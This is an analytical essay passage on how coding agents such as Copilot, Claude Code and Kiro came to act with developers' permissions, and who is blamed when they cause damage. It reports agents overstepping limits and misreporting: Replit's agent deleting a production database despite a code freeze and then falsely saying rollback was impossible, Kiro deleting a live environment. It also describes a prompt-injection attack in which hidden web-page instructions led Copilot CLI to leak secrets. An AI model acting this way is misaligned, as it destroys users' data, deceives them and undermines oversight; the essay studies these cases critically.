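A more serious objection is that a second account can weaken the control it is supposed to support. On GitHub, the permission to write to pull requests covers both opening them and submitting reviews. Suppose Dana's agent has a bot account with write access to a repository that requires one approval. Dana can open a pull request and have the bot approve it, or the bot can open one and Dana can approve it. Either way, the approval comes from a second account, but only one person has been involved. If the agent had used Dana's account, GitHub would have blocked the approval, because authors can't approve their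 own pull requests.

Before coding agents, GitHub faced a similar problem with Actions, its service for running automated jobs. In January 2022 it let organisations stop Actions from approving pull requests, and in May it let them stop Actions from creating pull requests too. GitHub (2022) wanted to reduce the risk that a user would merge a change that no other person had reviewed.

Teams can guard against a bot's approvals by requiring a review from a "code owner", a person or group in charge of certain files, and leaving the bot off the list, as Poehnelt suggests. But Dana can still approve the bot's work if Dana is a code owner. GitHub can discount the requester's approval for its own cloud agent because it records who made the request. It has no such record for a bot that Dana set up at home. Separation of duties can therefore be weaker when Dana and the bot act under two names with no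 recorded link than when they share one name. This favours the delegate version of the separate-actor view, in which the link is part of the record.

GitHub has given Copilot more of a colleague's role. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number a pull request needs. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The announcement makes no exception for pull requests written by Copilot's own cloud agent, which Copilot has been able to review automatically since August. If a team requires only one approval and turns the option on, Copilot's approval might therefore be enough for code that Copilot wrote.

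## Whether the name or the editor's design gave agents the developer's access

GitHub launched Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021, under the headline "Introducing GitHub Copilot: your AI pair programmer". It was an extension (an add-on) for VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and could only suggest text. As the developer typed, it suggested "whole lines or entire functions", which the developer accepted or ignored. Copilot became able to approve pull requests five years later.

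A tool that only suggests code has little need for its own identity. A suggestion has no effect until a person accepts it, and the same person then runs, commits and pushes the code. The developer listed as the author in git has therefore at least had the chance to read every line.

By 2025 Copilot could also run commands with the developer's permissions. The name "pair programmer" may have encouraged this, since human pair programmers share a computer. VS Code's design may have caused it, because the editor gives extensions wide access. Or the cause may be the operating system, which typically gives almost any program the permissions of whoever starts it. All three may have contributed, but they lead to different predictions about how much access agents get when they go by another name or run outside an editor.

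### From pair programmer to companion

GitHub opened Copilot to all developers in June 2022, after more than 1.2 million had joined the preview. In files where they had turned it on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. GitHub had "specifically designed" it as an editor extension so that nothing would get in the developer's way. At that point Copilot could only suggest code, though its suggestions could include whole tests and complex algorithms.

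In March 2023, GitHub announced a group of features called Copilot X (GitHub, 2023). The main one was a chat window in the editor that could use the developer's code and error messages, explain code and propose fixes. Another wrote pull request descriptions for the developer to review or change, and a third turned plain-English requests into shell commands. A wrong shell command can do more damage than a wrong line of code because it takes effect as soon as it runs, but the developer still decided whether to run it. GitHub still called Copilot "the AI pair programmer that started it all" and also described its goal as "a readily accessible AI assistant".

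By November GitHub was calling the chat feature "your AI companion". GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) also previewed Copilot Workspace, which would start from an issue, propose a plan that the developer could edit, change code across the repository and let the developer build and test the result. GitHub compared this to pair programming with "a partner that knows about every inch of the project". The comparison had begun with a tool that completed lines of code and now covered most of the work between a bug report and a pull request.

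### Agents in the editor, the terminal and the cloud

On February 6, 2025, GitHub released a preview of agent mode for VS Code, which made Copilot a coding agent. It chose which files to edit and proposed terminal commands until it had finished the task. It could also "infer additional tasks that were not specified" if the request depended on them (GitHub, 2025). A developer might therefore accept a result without having chosen, or noticed, every step toward it.

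Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, explained the name Copilot in the same announcement. He wrote that AI wasn't replacing developers and was "always on their side", but that "like any good first officer, Copilot can also fly by itself".

Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, called the new mode "an autonomous peer programmer". VS Code displayed each use of a tool, asked before running a terminal command and let the developer undo edits. Nikolic's list of planned features already included a way to approve certain commands automatically. Visual Studio Magazine's *New VS Code Release Polishes Experimental GitHub Copilot Agent Mode* (2025) pointed out that "pair" had become "peer", and suggested that the term might eventually become just "AI programmer". But when agent mode reached JetBrains' editors, Eclipse and Xcode that May, Microsoft's *Agent mode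 for every developer* (2025) called it "an autonomous pair programmer".

Other agents worked without an editor. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, also from February 2025, introduced Claude Code as a tool for the terminal, where developers type commands. Anthropic called it "an active collaborator" that could edit files, run tests and "commit and push code to GitHub". GitHub released a preview of its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, in September. GitHub (2025) described it as "an AI collaborator" and advertised that it could access the developer's repositories and pull requests "all authenticated with your existing GitHub account".

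GitHub launched its cloud agent in May 2025, between these two releases. GitHub wrote that a developer could assign it an issue "just as you would assign the same issue to one of your team members". The cloud agent worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on GitHub's servers, while agent mode normally ran on the developer's own computer. Within four months, GitHub had introduced both agents under the Copilot brand, though agent mode had the developer's access and the cloud agent had its own.

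GitHub's language has since moved further from the editor. *GitHub's Introducing Agent HQ* declares that "AI isn't just a tool anymore", which sounds like the separate-actor view, but the same sentence calls AI "an integral part of the development experience" and offers Copilot's popularity as evidence, with 80% of new developers using it in their first week. When Copilot CLI left preview in February 2026, GitHub (2026) called it a "terminal-native coding agent". In June, GitHub (2026) presented a new desktop app as "a control center for agent-native development". The same day, GitHub (2026) described Copilot as evolving from "an in-editor assistant into an agentic coding partner" that acts on a developer's behalf.

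### Fewer approvals under the same login

The makers of the first local agents relied heavily on approval to reassure developers. Anthropic promised that Claude Code would keep them "in the loop at every step", and stated on an early product page, *Your code’s new collaborator*, that it "Never modifies your files without explicit approval". GitHub said of Copilot CLI that "nothing happens without your explicit approval". If a person actually considers and approves each action, it is fairly reasonable to treat them all as that person's actions, much as it was with suggested lines of code.

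Many people no longer use these agents the way those promises describe. Claude Code now starts in its automatic mode, which doesn't ask before most actions. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and VS Code. With this setting, a language model assesses Copilot's requests to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Requests the model classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the developer decides on the rest. Developers can instead choose manual approval or allow everything.

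The developer doesn't have to be at the computer either. In August, Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* that an agent should continue its work "even when you're not actively watching". A VS Code session can now continue after the developer closes the window, and the developer can reconnect from another machine or a browser. A developer who has closed the window can't object before the agent acts, as a human pair programmer could, but the agent may still be using that developer's login.

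### How VS Code runs an extension

Until recently, agent sessions in VS Code ran in the same place as its extensions. This is a process called the extension host. A process is a running program with its own area of memory, which the operating system keeps apart from the memory of other programs. On an ordinary desktop installation it works like this:

1. The developer opens a VS Code window, and the editor starts an extension host for that window.
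2. Each extension stays unloaded until something happens that it has registered for. An extension for Markdown, a simple text format, loads when the developer opens a Markdown file.
3. The extension host runs the extension's code in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. To change what the developer sees, the extension has to go through VS Code's programming interface, which doesn't let it redraw the window freely.
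4. For files, network connections and other programs, the extension can bypass VS Code. Node.js has functions for all of these, and the extension can call them directly.
5. The operating system allows whatever the developer's account may do, as it would for any other program the developer started.

Microsoft separated the extension host from the rest of the editor to keep VS Code fast and stable. An older documentation page, *Our Approach to Extensibility*, says the user should be able to "open, type or save files at any time", regardless of what extensions are doing. *Extension Host* says the separation prevents extensions from slowing down startup, slowing down the interface or modifying it, but doesn't mention protecting files or passwords.

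According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, the extension host "has the same permissions as VS Code itself". An extension can read and write files, make network requests, run other programs and change the project's settings. A malicious extension could therefore delete the file the developer is editing, although an extension that freezes won't stop the developer from typing.

JetBrains editors such as IntelliJ IDEA generally run plugins inside the editor's own process, so a badly written plugin can freeze or crash the whole editor. VS Code runs extensions in a separate process, which makes the editor much more reliable but does almost nothing to limit what extensions can access. In both editors, the code normally runs under the developer's account and can read the same files as the developer.

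Copilot didn't gain new permissions when it became an agent. The extension that suggested lines of code in 2021 already ran in a process that could open the developer's keys or start a shell, but GitHub hadn't built a feature that used this access. Agent mode let a language model's output determine which files the extension changed and which commands it proposed.

### Attempts to restrict extensions

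Some developers have wanted editors to require the user's permission for what extensions do, as phones require it before an app uses the camera or reads the contacts. In *A Letter to Microsoft*, the security company Koi complains that VS Code has no permission model. An extension that should only change the editor's colours can run code and read files without the user's permission. Someone requested permissions for extensions in 2018, and Microsoft still hadn't addressed the request when Koi wrote. Koi has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft's documentation confirms that extensions have this access.

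With permissions of this kind, the Copilot extension could have declared in 2021 that it read open files and contacted GitHub's servers. In 2025, GitHub would have had to ask for permission to run programs as well, and developers would have seen the request and could have refused it.

Microsoft has also restricted the editor's window. *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing* (Pasero, 2022) describes a project, begun in early 2020, that removed the window's access to Node.js. VS Code uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs out of web pages, and Electron had long allowed those pages to use Node.js. An attacker who got code into the window could therefore read files or run programs, and the editor had had security holes of this type. The window now has to send a message to another process whenever it needs something from the system.

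The extension host had been a child of the window's process, so the team had to move it. Their requirements included "Full Node.js support" and the ability to start other programs. Electron offered nothing suitable, so they added a feature to it. Microsoft's engineers spent almost three years removing the window's system access, but they deliberately kept that access for extensions. They wanted to preserve most of the existing behaviour, and many extensions would presumably have stopped working without system access.

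Since version 1.97, released in early 2025, VS Code has asked developers to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install one of that publisher's extensions. Trusting the publisher means also trusting the publishers of any extensions the new one depends on. VS Code automatically trusts the publishers of extensions that were already installed. Microsoft's extension store also scans extensions for malware, test-runs them on an isolated machine, and can have VS Code uninstall any that turn out to be malicious.

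These measures help against dishonest publishers. They do much less about an honest publisher's agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page, because the harmful command doesn't exist yet when Microsoft scans the extension. The trust prompt also doesn't let a developer accept Copilot's suggestions but refuse its commands, since the only choice is to trust the publisher or not install the extension.

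With a separate warning, VS Code makes the developer decide whether to trust the code in a project folder. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (February 2026) covers an argument about attacks that exploit this decision. A member of the VS Code team who posts as Tyriar admitted that the editor can't determine what the user is allowing, because "extensions could do all sorts of things". Tyriar still thought it was "really on the user" not to dismiss a giant warning. That is a lot to expect of the user if even the editor's developers can't list what clicking yes allows. Tyriar also agreed with commenters that AI had made the area more complicated and that VS Code needed better sandboxing.

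### Comparing agents with different names and designs

Comparing several agents makes the three explanations easier to judge. The last column lists each agent's default access, except in the row for the local sandbox, which the developer or employer has to turn on.

| Agent | Its maker's description | Where it runs | What it can access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot agent mode (2025) | "Autonomous peer programmer" | In VS Code on the developer's computer | What the developer's account can |
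| Claude Code (2025) | "Active collaborator" | In a terminal on the developer's computer | What the developer's account can |
| Copilot CLI (2025) | "AI collaborator" | In a terminal on the developer's computer | What the developer's account can |
| Copilot CLI in a local sandbox (2026) | "Agentic coding partner" | In a terminal, with limits that the operating system enforces | What the sandbox policy allows |
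| Copilot cloud agent (2025) | Like a team member | In a virtual machine on GitHub's servers | One repository, with pushes only to its own branches |

The name is the weakest of the three explanations. All five descriptions present the agent as some kind of colleague, but only three of the agents have the developer's full access. The term "pair programmer" was also in use for more than three years before Copilot could run commands. Programs that aren't presented as colleagues, such as Solitaire, also get their user's permissions.

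GitHub's descriptions could be read as evidence that the name influenced the access agents got. GitHub compared the cloud agent to a team member, who would have their own account, while a pair programmer works at somebody else's keyboard. But GitHub may have chosen the words to fit the product, since an agent that works in the background and submits a pull request does resemble a team member. "Peer programmer" also fits this reading badly, because a peer sounds like a person with their own login, and agent mode didn't get one.

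VS Code's design explains agent mode's access better than the name does, because the agent reached the developer's files through it. It can't explain coding agents' access in general, because Claude Code and Copilot CLI have the same access and don't depend on an editor extension. It may not explain all of agent mode's access either. According to Pasero, by late 2022 VS Code's built-in terminal ran under a third process, no longer under the window's process or the extension host. If agent mode's commands run in that terminal, as Nikolic's description suggests, they would have had the developer's permissions even if Microsoft had locked down the extension host.

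Microsoft has since moved agents out of the extension host. *VS Code 1.129 Moves Agent Sessions Out of the Editor Window* explains that sessions used to end when their window closed, and that agents such as Copilot, Claude and Codex now run in a dedicated process called the Agent Host. According to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, the extension host still manages extensions, which can still supply tools to an agent. Microsoft made the change so that sessions could outlast a window and work with different agents. Restricting what the agents can access is a separate step, which GitHub announced for Agent Host sessions in October.

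VS Code can also run extensions with less access. Some can run inside a web browser, without Node.js, and others on a remote machine or in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. An extension on a remote machine works with that machine's files and programs. The same extension can therefore have very different access depending on where it runs, which suggests that the operating system or browser around it determines its access more than its being an extension does.

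### What changes when the operating system sets limits

Local sandboxing comes close to an experiment on whether the name or the design gave agents this access, because it changes the limits on Copilot without changing its name or the agent itself. In the June 2026 preview, a developer could type a command in a Copilot session to restrict file and network access for the shell commands Copilot started after that. The general release in October (GitHub, 2026) also covers other tools and can withhold saved credentials for git and GitHub's command-line program. Employers can require the sandbox and set limits that developers can't weaken.

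The sandbox uses Microsoft software that translates one policy into the controls built into Windows, macOS and Linux. GitHub (2026) explains that in the Copilot app, a sandboxed shell stops with an error if the operating system can't enforce the policy. Copilot is still called an "agentic coding partner", and the policy applies whichever language model it uses. Only the operating system's limits on the agent have changed, and they remove much of its access.

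This is good evidence that the operating system's default is the main reason local agents can read the developer's files and start programs. When sandboxing arrived in the Copilot app in September, it was off by default, so agents still ran without it unless developers turned it on.

But an agent's maker can override the default. OpenAI's Codex runs on the same operating systems and starts with its network access turned off. The operating system made it easy to ship an agent with the developer's full access, but GitHub still chose to release Copilot CLI that way in September 2025. It added a sandbox the following June.

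The operating system's default also doesn't explain whose name appears on GitHub. A program that can read a saved token can use it, but GitHub instructs developers to log in to Copilot CLI with their GitHub account when they install it. GitHub had by then been running its cloud agent for four months, so it knew how to build an agent with its own identity and restrictions, but it advertised Copilot CLI's use of the existing login as a convenience.

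GitHub's cloud sandboxes show that where an agent runs and whose login it uses are separate decisions. A developer can run a Copilot CLI session on a temporary Linux machine that GitHub hosts, where the agent can't reach the files on their laptop. GitHub says the session still uses the developer's "existing Copilot CLI authentication", with no keys to manage.

### Why nobody had to ask for the access

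In February 2025, a developer who wanted to try agent mode had to download the test edition of VS Code, turn on a setting and pick "Agent" from a menu. The Copilot extension already had access to the developer's files and programs, so none of these steps granted it. The developer was asked to approve individual commands, but nobody was asked whether the agent should have the account's permissions.

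Setting up a separate account for the agent would have forced somebody to decide what it could access. An extension that many developers had installed years earlier prompted no such decision, even after it became an agent.

The pair-programmer framing may have helped agents gain the developer's access. GitHub kept the brand and much of the language as Copilot went from suggesting lines to planning and carrying out tasks. People who had accepted a pair programmer in their editor had less reason to see agent mode as a new party whose access needed approval. The comparison also makes a shared login look ordinary, because human pairs work at one computer, usually under one person's account. It also fits approval prompts, which let the developer say no, as a partner could.

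But convenience could have produced the same result. Using the existing login saves the developer from setting up a second account and saves GitHub from explaining why one is necessary. A terminal agent with a plain name like "Command Runner" would probably have used the developer's login too. Much of the reason Copilot didn't ask for permission is that VS Code had no permission system for extensions, so Copilot couldn't have requested a new permission even if GitHub had wanted it to.

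The announcements from GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic don't show whether the pair-programmer name affected the agents' design. They show that the name came first, the ability to run commands came later, and the approvals loosened after that. Events would probably have followed the same order if the name had made no difference. GitHub's internal records might provide stronger evidence if they showed that engineers had considered a separate identity for agent mode and dropped it because a pair programmer wouldn't need one. Researchers could also give engineers the same specification for an agent, call it a pair programmer for half of them and an automated service for the rest, and ask everyone to choose its account and permissions. If the first group gave the agent the developer's login more often, the name would have affected their choice.

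## Who is held responsible when an agent does damage

When developers sign up for a coding agent, they usually accept terms of service that make them bear the loss if the agent deletes a database.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 documents of this kind from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Replit, a service for building and running apps in a web browser. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership, liability and the use of customers' data. They last opened the documents on February 12, 2026. Providers revise their terms often (OpenAI's were six weeks old then), so some of the wording may have changed since.

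### Responsibility under the terms of service

Under these terms, users generally get rights in the AI's output and take responsibility for it. OpenAI, for example, gives its rights in the output to the user, who "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

If a coding agent wipes a server, the compensation its user can recover depends on the contract's clauses about warranties, liability caps and indemnity. Owning the agent's output is little help to the user in that situation.

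Providers widely disclaim warranties, which are promises that a product will work as described. Anthropic supplies its services "AS IS" and warns that use is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". Replit warns that code from its AI "may be erroneous or incomplete".

A liability cap limits what a provider has to pay even if it is at fault. Anthropic's consumer terms set the limit at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. A developer who had paid $120 and lost data worth $50,000 could recover at most $120 if a court enforced the cap. Treude did not examine Anthropic's contracts with businesses, which may differ.

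An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and in these documents users make most of them. Replit's users must cover any loss their use of the platform causes Replit. JetBrains asks for similar protection against claims about users' inputs and outputs. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has a narrower indemnity that covers unauthorised use, violations of the law or of other people's rights, and content that the user submits. If a developer's agent on Replit damages a client's records and the client sues Replit, the developer may owe Replit the cost of the lawsuit as well as whatever they owe the client.

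OpenAI, in turn, promises to cover business customers against certain claims about output. Customers lose this protection if they turned off or ignored the relevant safety features, and it doesn't apply to beta services. Companies often release new agent features as betas or previews, so customers may have less protection while a feature is new.

Treude mainly criticises the terms for treating whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, "effectively collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'", which writes the tool view into the contract. The same clause covers both a suggested line of code that the user read and accepted and an hour of commands that the user never watched. Anthropic's terms do distinguish an agent's actions from its outputs, with a separate definition of "Actions" that includes "software manipulation" and "system interactions". But the warning in capital letters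 lists these actions too, so the user also bears the risk for them.

In Treude's view, this arrangement makes sense for a closely supervised tool, because a person who sees each suggestion can reject the bad ones and can reasonably be held responsible for the ones they keep. It fits less well when an agent plans and carries out many steps by itself, because the terms still rely on the user being able to check the results, which gets harder as the agent does more. Treude also points out that these duties rarely appear in the product itself, so a developer may see them only when creating an account.

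Providers can reasonably reply that a company charging a small monthly fee doesn't know whether a customer's database is worth $50 or $5 million, or whether the customer has a backup. The customer knows both, and is usually in a better position to prevent the loss or insure against it. Treude leaves open whether terms written for assistants are still adequate for agents, and doesn't argue that providers should pay more.

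The terms also bind only the user and the provider, so they don't determine whom a company blames internally or whom the public blames. When an agent caused trouble at Amazon, Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer who used it, and ran the service that went down.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make some changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Last Week in AWS,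 a newsletter that comments on the company, describes the step as a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds cloud systems from a template.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. The employees described another recent outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. "The outages were small but entirely foreseeable," one senior employee said.

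Amazon published what GeekWire called "an unusually pointed public rebuttal". Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The fault was in a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It described the event as extremely limited, with one service down in one of its 39 regions and no inquiries from customers. Afterwards it had introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". (Production means the live systems that customers depend on.)

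A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that this made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting.

### Where the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions, and Amazon tightened its requirement for a second person's review only after the outage.

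Amazon's account explains why the deletion was possible, since AWS would have rejected the command if the role's permissions had been narrower, but not why anyone or anything tried to delete a live system. The Financial Times's sources explain the attempt by saying that the agent chose to delete it. Both the broad permissions and the agent's choice were necessary for the outage.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but that doesn't show that an engineer, or a tool that doesn't pick its own commands, would have done so. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Figures would make that a good answer, but neither Amazon's post nor the press coverage gives error rates for agents or for people.

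One factual dispute between Amazon and the employees is how unusual the permissions were. Amazon said that a single role was broader than it should have been, in which case correcting that role would have removed the immediate problem. The employees said that the AI tools generally had whatever access the operator had, so any engineer with access to live systems could have had a similar accident. The new rule on peer review goes further than correcting one role. The Decoder thinks the rule's timing casts some doubt on the claim of simple user error, though a careful company might well tighten a general rule after a single incident.

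The accounts also conflict over the second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon had also said the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in an internal system or outside AWS. In that case, Amazon and its employees are describing the same event in very different terms.

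The disagreement about scale is partly about wording. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. It described the same affected region as one of 39 regions in its post and as one of two in mainland China in its statement to The Decoder.

Both accounts leave out the two facts that would help most, which are whether Kiro asked for authorization that day and who configured the role. Amazon says only that Kiro asks by default. If an engineer clicked "yes" to deleting a live environment, most people would call that user error. If somebody had turned the prompts off, it matters who did so and whether Amazon allowed it. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that nobody approved the individual steps. As The Stack noticed, Amazon also didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the new rule is about access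 for agents.

### The outages on Amazon's shopping site

Three weeks later Amazon published a second correction, this time about outages on its shopping site. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) writes that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted that reference before the staff meeting about the outages.

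Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had allowed an engineering team's "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. In a more detailed explanation quoted in Fortune (2026), Amazon said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

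A mistake that began with an agent's bad advice can hardly be unrelated to AI. The agent relied on a wiki that somebody had let go out of date, and the engineer relied on the agent. The term "user error" covers only the engineer's part. Amazon did also blame its own systems for letting the error spread, and it said that AI had written none of the code involved.

### GitHub's answer on Copilot CLI

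GitHub supplies a product that other people run, so its position is closer to the one in the terms of service. After Adversa AI used a web page to extract secrets from Copilot CLI, GitHub declined to call this a vulnerability because the user had chosen the untrusted content. The technology news site The Register published GitHub's response on October 6, 2026.

This view has some merit. The agent was in autopilot mode, which the user has to choose. Security teams often reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that gets an attacker past a protection the product is supposed to provide. A user who switches off the approval prompts has given up the main protection that GitHub advertised for Copilot CLI.

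But "untrusted content" describes most of the web, and developers read unfamiliar pages all day. The user in this test couldn't see the hidden instructions, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. The result also depended on the language model. Heaton reports that one model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. With Copilot's model setting on "Auto", the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model they get, according to Adversa AI. Two developers could open the same page with the same settings, and only one would lose their passwords. It seems odd to explain that difference by the users' choices, which were the same.

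GitHub also screens some of what its cloud agent reads. It strips hidden comments from issues before the agent sees them, which suggests that GitHub doesn't consider screening entirely the user's job.

Heaton takes GitHub's answer to mean that the customer is responsible for both the content and the agent's access. Heaton therefore advises developers to keep production passwords off their laptops, choose the model themselves and leave confirmation prompts on when the agent reads something they didn't write. Heaton's firm sells this kind of advice, but the steps are sensible even for someone who thinks GitHub should have accepted more responsibility.

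### Replit's apology

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent in a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. It then told him, wrongly, that a rollback couldn't restore the data, and Lemkin recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin's complaint treated the agent both as a tool and as something that can disobey orders. "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool", he wrote in posts quoted by The Stack, but he asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

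Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the company's agent had deleted the data and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He didn't blame Lemkin. According to NDTV, he promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). It also worked on its system for restoring data and on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but can't change the code.

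Replit had good reasons to accept the blame. It ran both the agent and the database, and it hadn't yet built a separation between the databases into the product, so Lemkin couldn't have relied on one. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change anything, and he had a large audience.

Still, apologizing publicly is different from accepting legal liability. The version of Replit's terms that Treude examined is dated August 8, 2025, 19 days after Masad's post. It disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of content on the service and includes the clause requiring users to cover Replit's losses. Masad accepted the blame and offered a refund to one customer, but the terms don't promise similar treatment to the next customer who loses a database.

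### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, because the failure appears to be human.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots and gave much less space to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

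The rules for certifying autopilots also made pilots the obvious people to blame. Under those rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. After that, any failure counts as the pilot's, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Kiro's approval prompts can have a similar effect. If the agent requests approval before it acts, or would have done so under its default settings, any damage looks like the user's mistake.

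Elish doesn't think this happens in every accident. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, but the technicians who operated it largely escaped blame. The machine had a proven software fault, and it indicated to the technician that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had assigned fault to the manufacturer.

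Elish compares these cases to identify conditions in which a moral crumple zone is likely to form. The accident gets a lot of publicity, and people assign blame immediately. The operator can see at least part of what is wrong but lacks the information or power to fix it. The system works as designed, so there is no obvious defect to blame.

Like supporters of the tool view, Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable. But Elish objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error, when it could equally be a designer's or a manager's.

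### Which cases fit

The table compares the Amazon, GitHub and Replit cases with Elish's idea. It adds the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who lost a database while using Claude Code.

| Case | Who took the blame | What that person or company controlled | Moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | An unnamed engineer, along with Amazon's access controls | Unclear, because Amazon hasn't said who set up the role or whether Kiro asked | Partly |
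| Amazon's shopping site | An engineering team, along with Amazon's systems | Whether to follow the agent's advice | Partly |
| Copilot CLI test | The user | The web page and the autopilot mode, but not always the model | Largely, though nobody suffered real damage |
| Replit deletion | Replit | The agent and the database | No |
| Grigorev's deletion | Grigorev, by his own account | The setup and the approvals | Hardly |

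The Kiro case has most of the features on Elish's list. Within a day or so of a major newspaper's report on the outage, Amazon blamed the user and insisted that the cause was "not AI". Nobody has suggested that Kiro malfunctioned. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it also had a commercial reason to protect the product's reputation. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption. An engineer under such pressure is less free to decide whether to use an agent than "user error" implies.

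However, the case fits only partly. Amazon didn't name the engineer, and the press coverage doesn't mention any punishment. A misconfigured role can be an organisation's failure as much as an individual's, and Amazon responded by changing its own rules. The engineer may also have had plenty of control. If they set up the role themselves and approved the deletion, they made an ordinary mistake.

The Copilot CLI case is a closer match to Therac-25, even though it was only a test. The user couldn't see the attack, much as the technicians couldn't see the overdose. The technicians escaped blame partly because investigators could show that the software was defective. But GitHub decided not to call the finding a vulnerability, so Copilot CLI officially has no defect here, and only the user is left to blame.

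Replit resembles the Therac-25 in this respect. Masad called the agent's behaviour unacceptable, treating it as a fault in the product. But he did so within days, under heavy publicity, when Elish would expect the user to be blamed. So publicity doesn't always protect the technology. It may hurt the company when the person harmed is a customer with an audience rather than an employee who can't easily speak in public.

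Grigorev is the clearest case of a user who deserved much of the blame, and he said so without being pressed. He was using Claude Code to update a website. He had made a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data, which he later restored with help from AWS support. Nolan quotes him as writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had decided how much to approve, and by letting the agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

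### Somebody set the permissions

An obvious reply is that somebody set the permissions, whether by configuring a role or by putting Copilot CLI into autopilot. A person who loses control of an agent halfway through a task had control at the start, when they decided what it could access and when it had to ask for approval. By that standard, the people in these cases are unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who didn't design the autopilot and couldn't have changed its settings to prevent the crash.

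The reply is convincing in Grigorev's case, and he would probably agree with it, but it is less convincing when one person sets the permissions and another takes the blame. In a large company, the team that manages roles is often separate from the engineers who use them. If AWS was organized this way, there was a user error, but someone other than the engineer using Kiro made it.

The reply also assumes that whoever granted the permission meant an agent to have it. Suppose a company lets Dana delete live systems in case an emergency calls for it, and Dana doesn't use the permission for five years. The company's decision was sound because it relied on Dana's judgment as well as on the role. A coding agent that Dana starts can use the same role but doesn't have Dana's judgment, so the permission is now much more dangerous, even though nobody has changed a setting. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions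 than expected" may describe a situation like this, where the permissions were acceptable until something other than the engineer began to use them.

The reply is right that controlling permissions is usually the best way to prevent the damage. Amazon added a second reviewer, and Replit separated its databases. Both changes limit the harm from a bad decision, whether an agent or a person makes it. GitHub's local sandbox also limits the harm from an agent's mistakes, but only if someone enables it.

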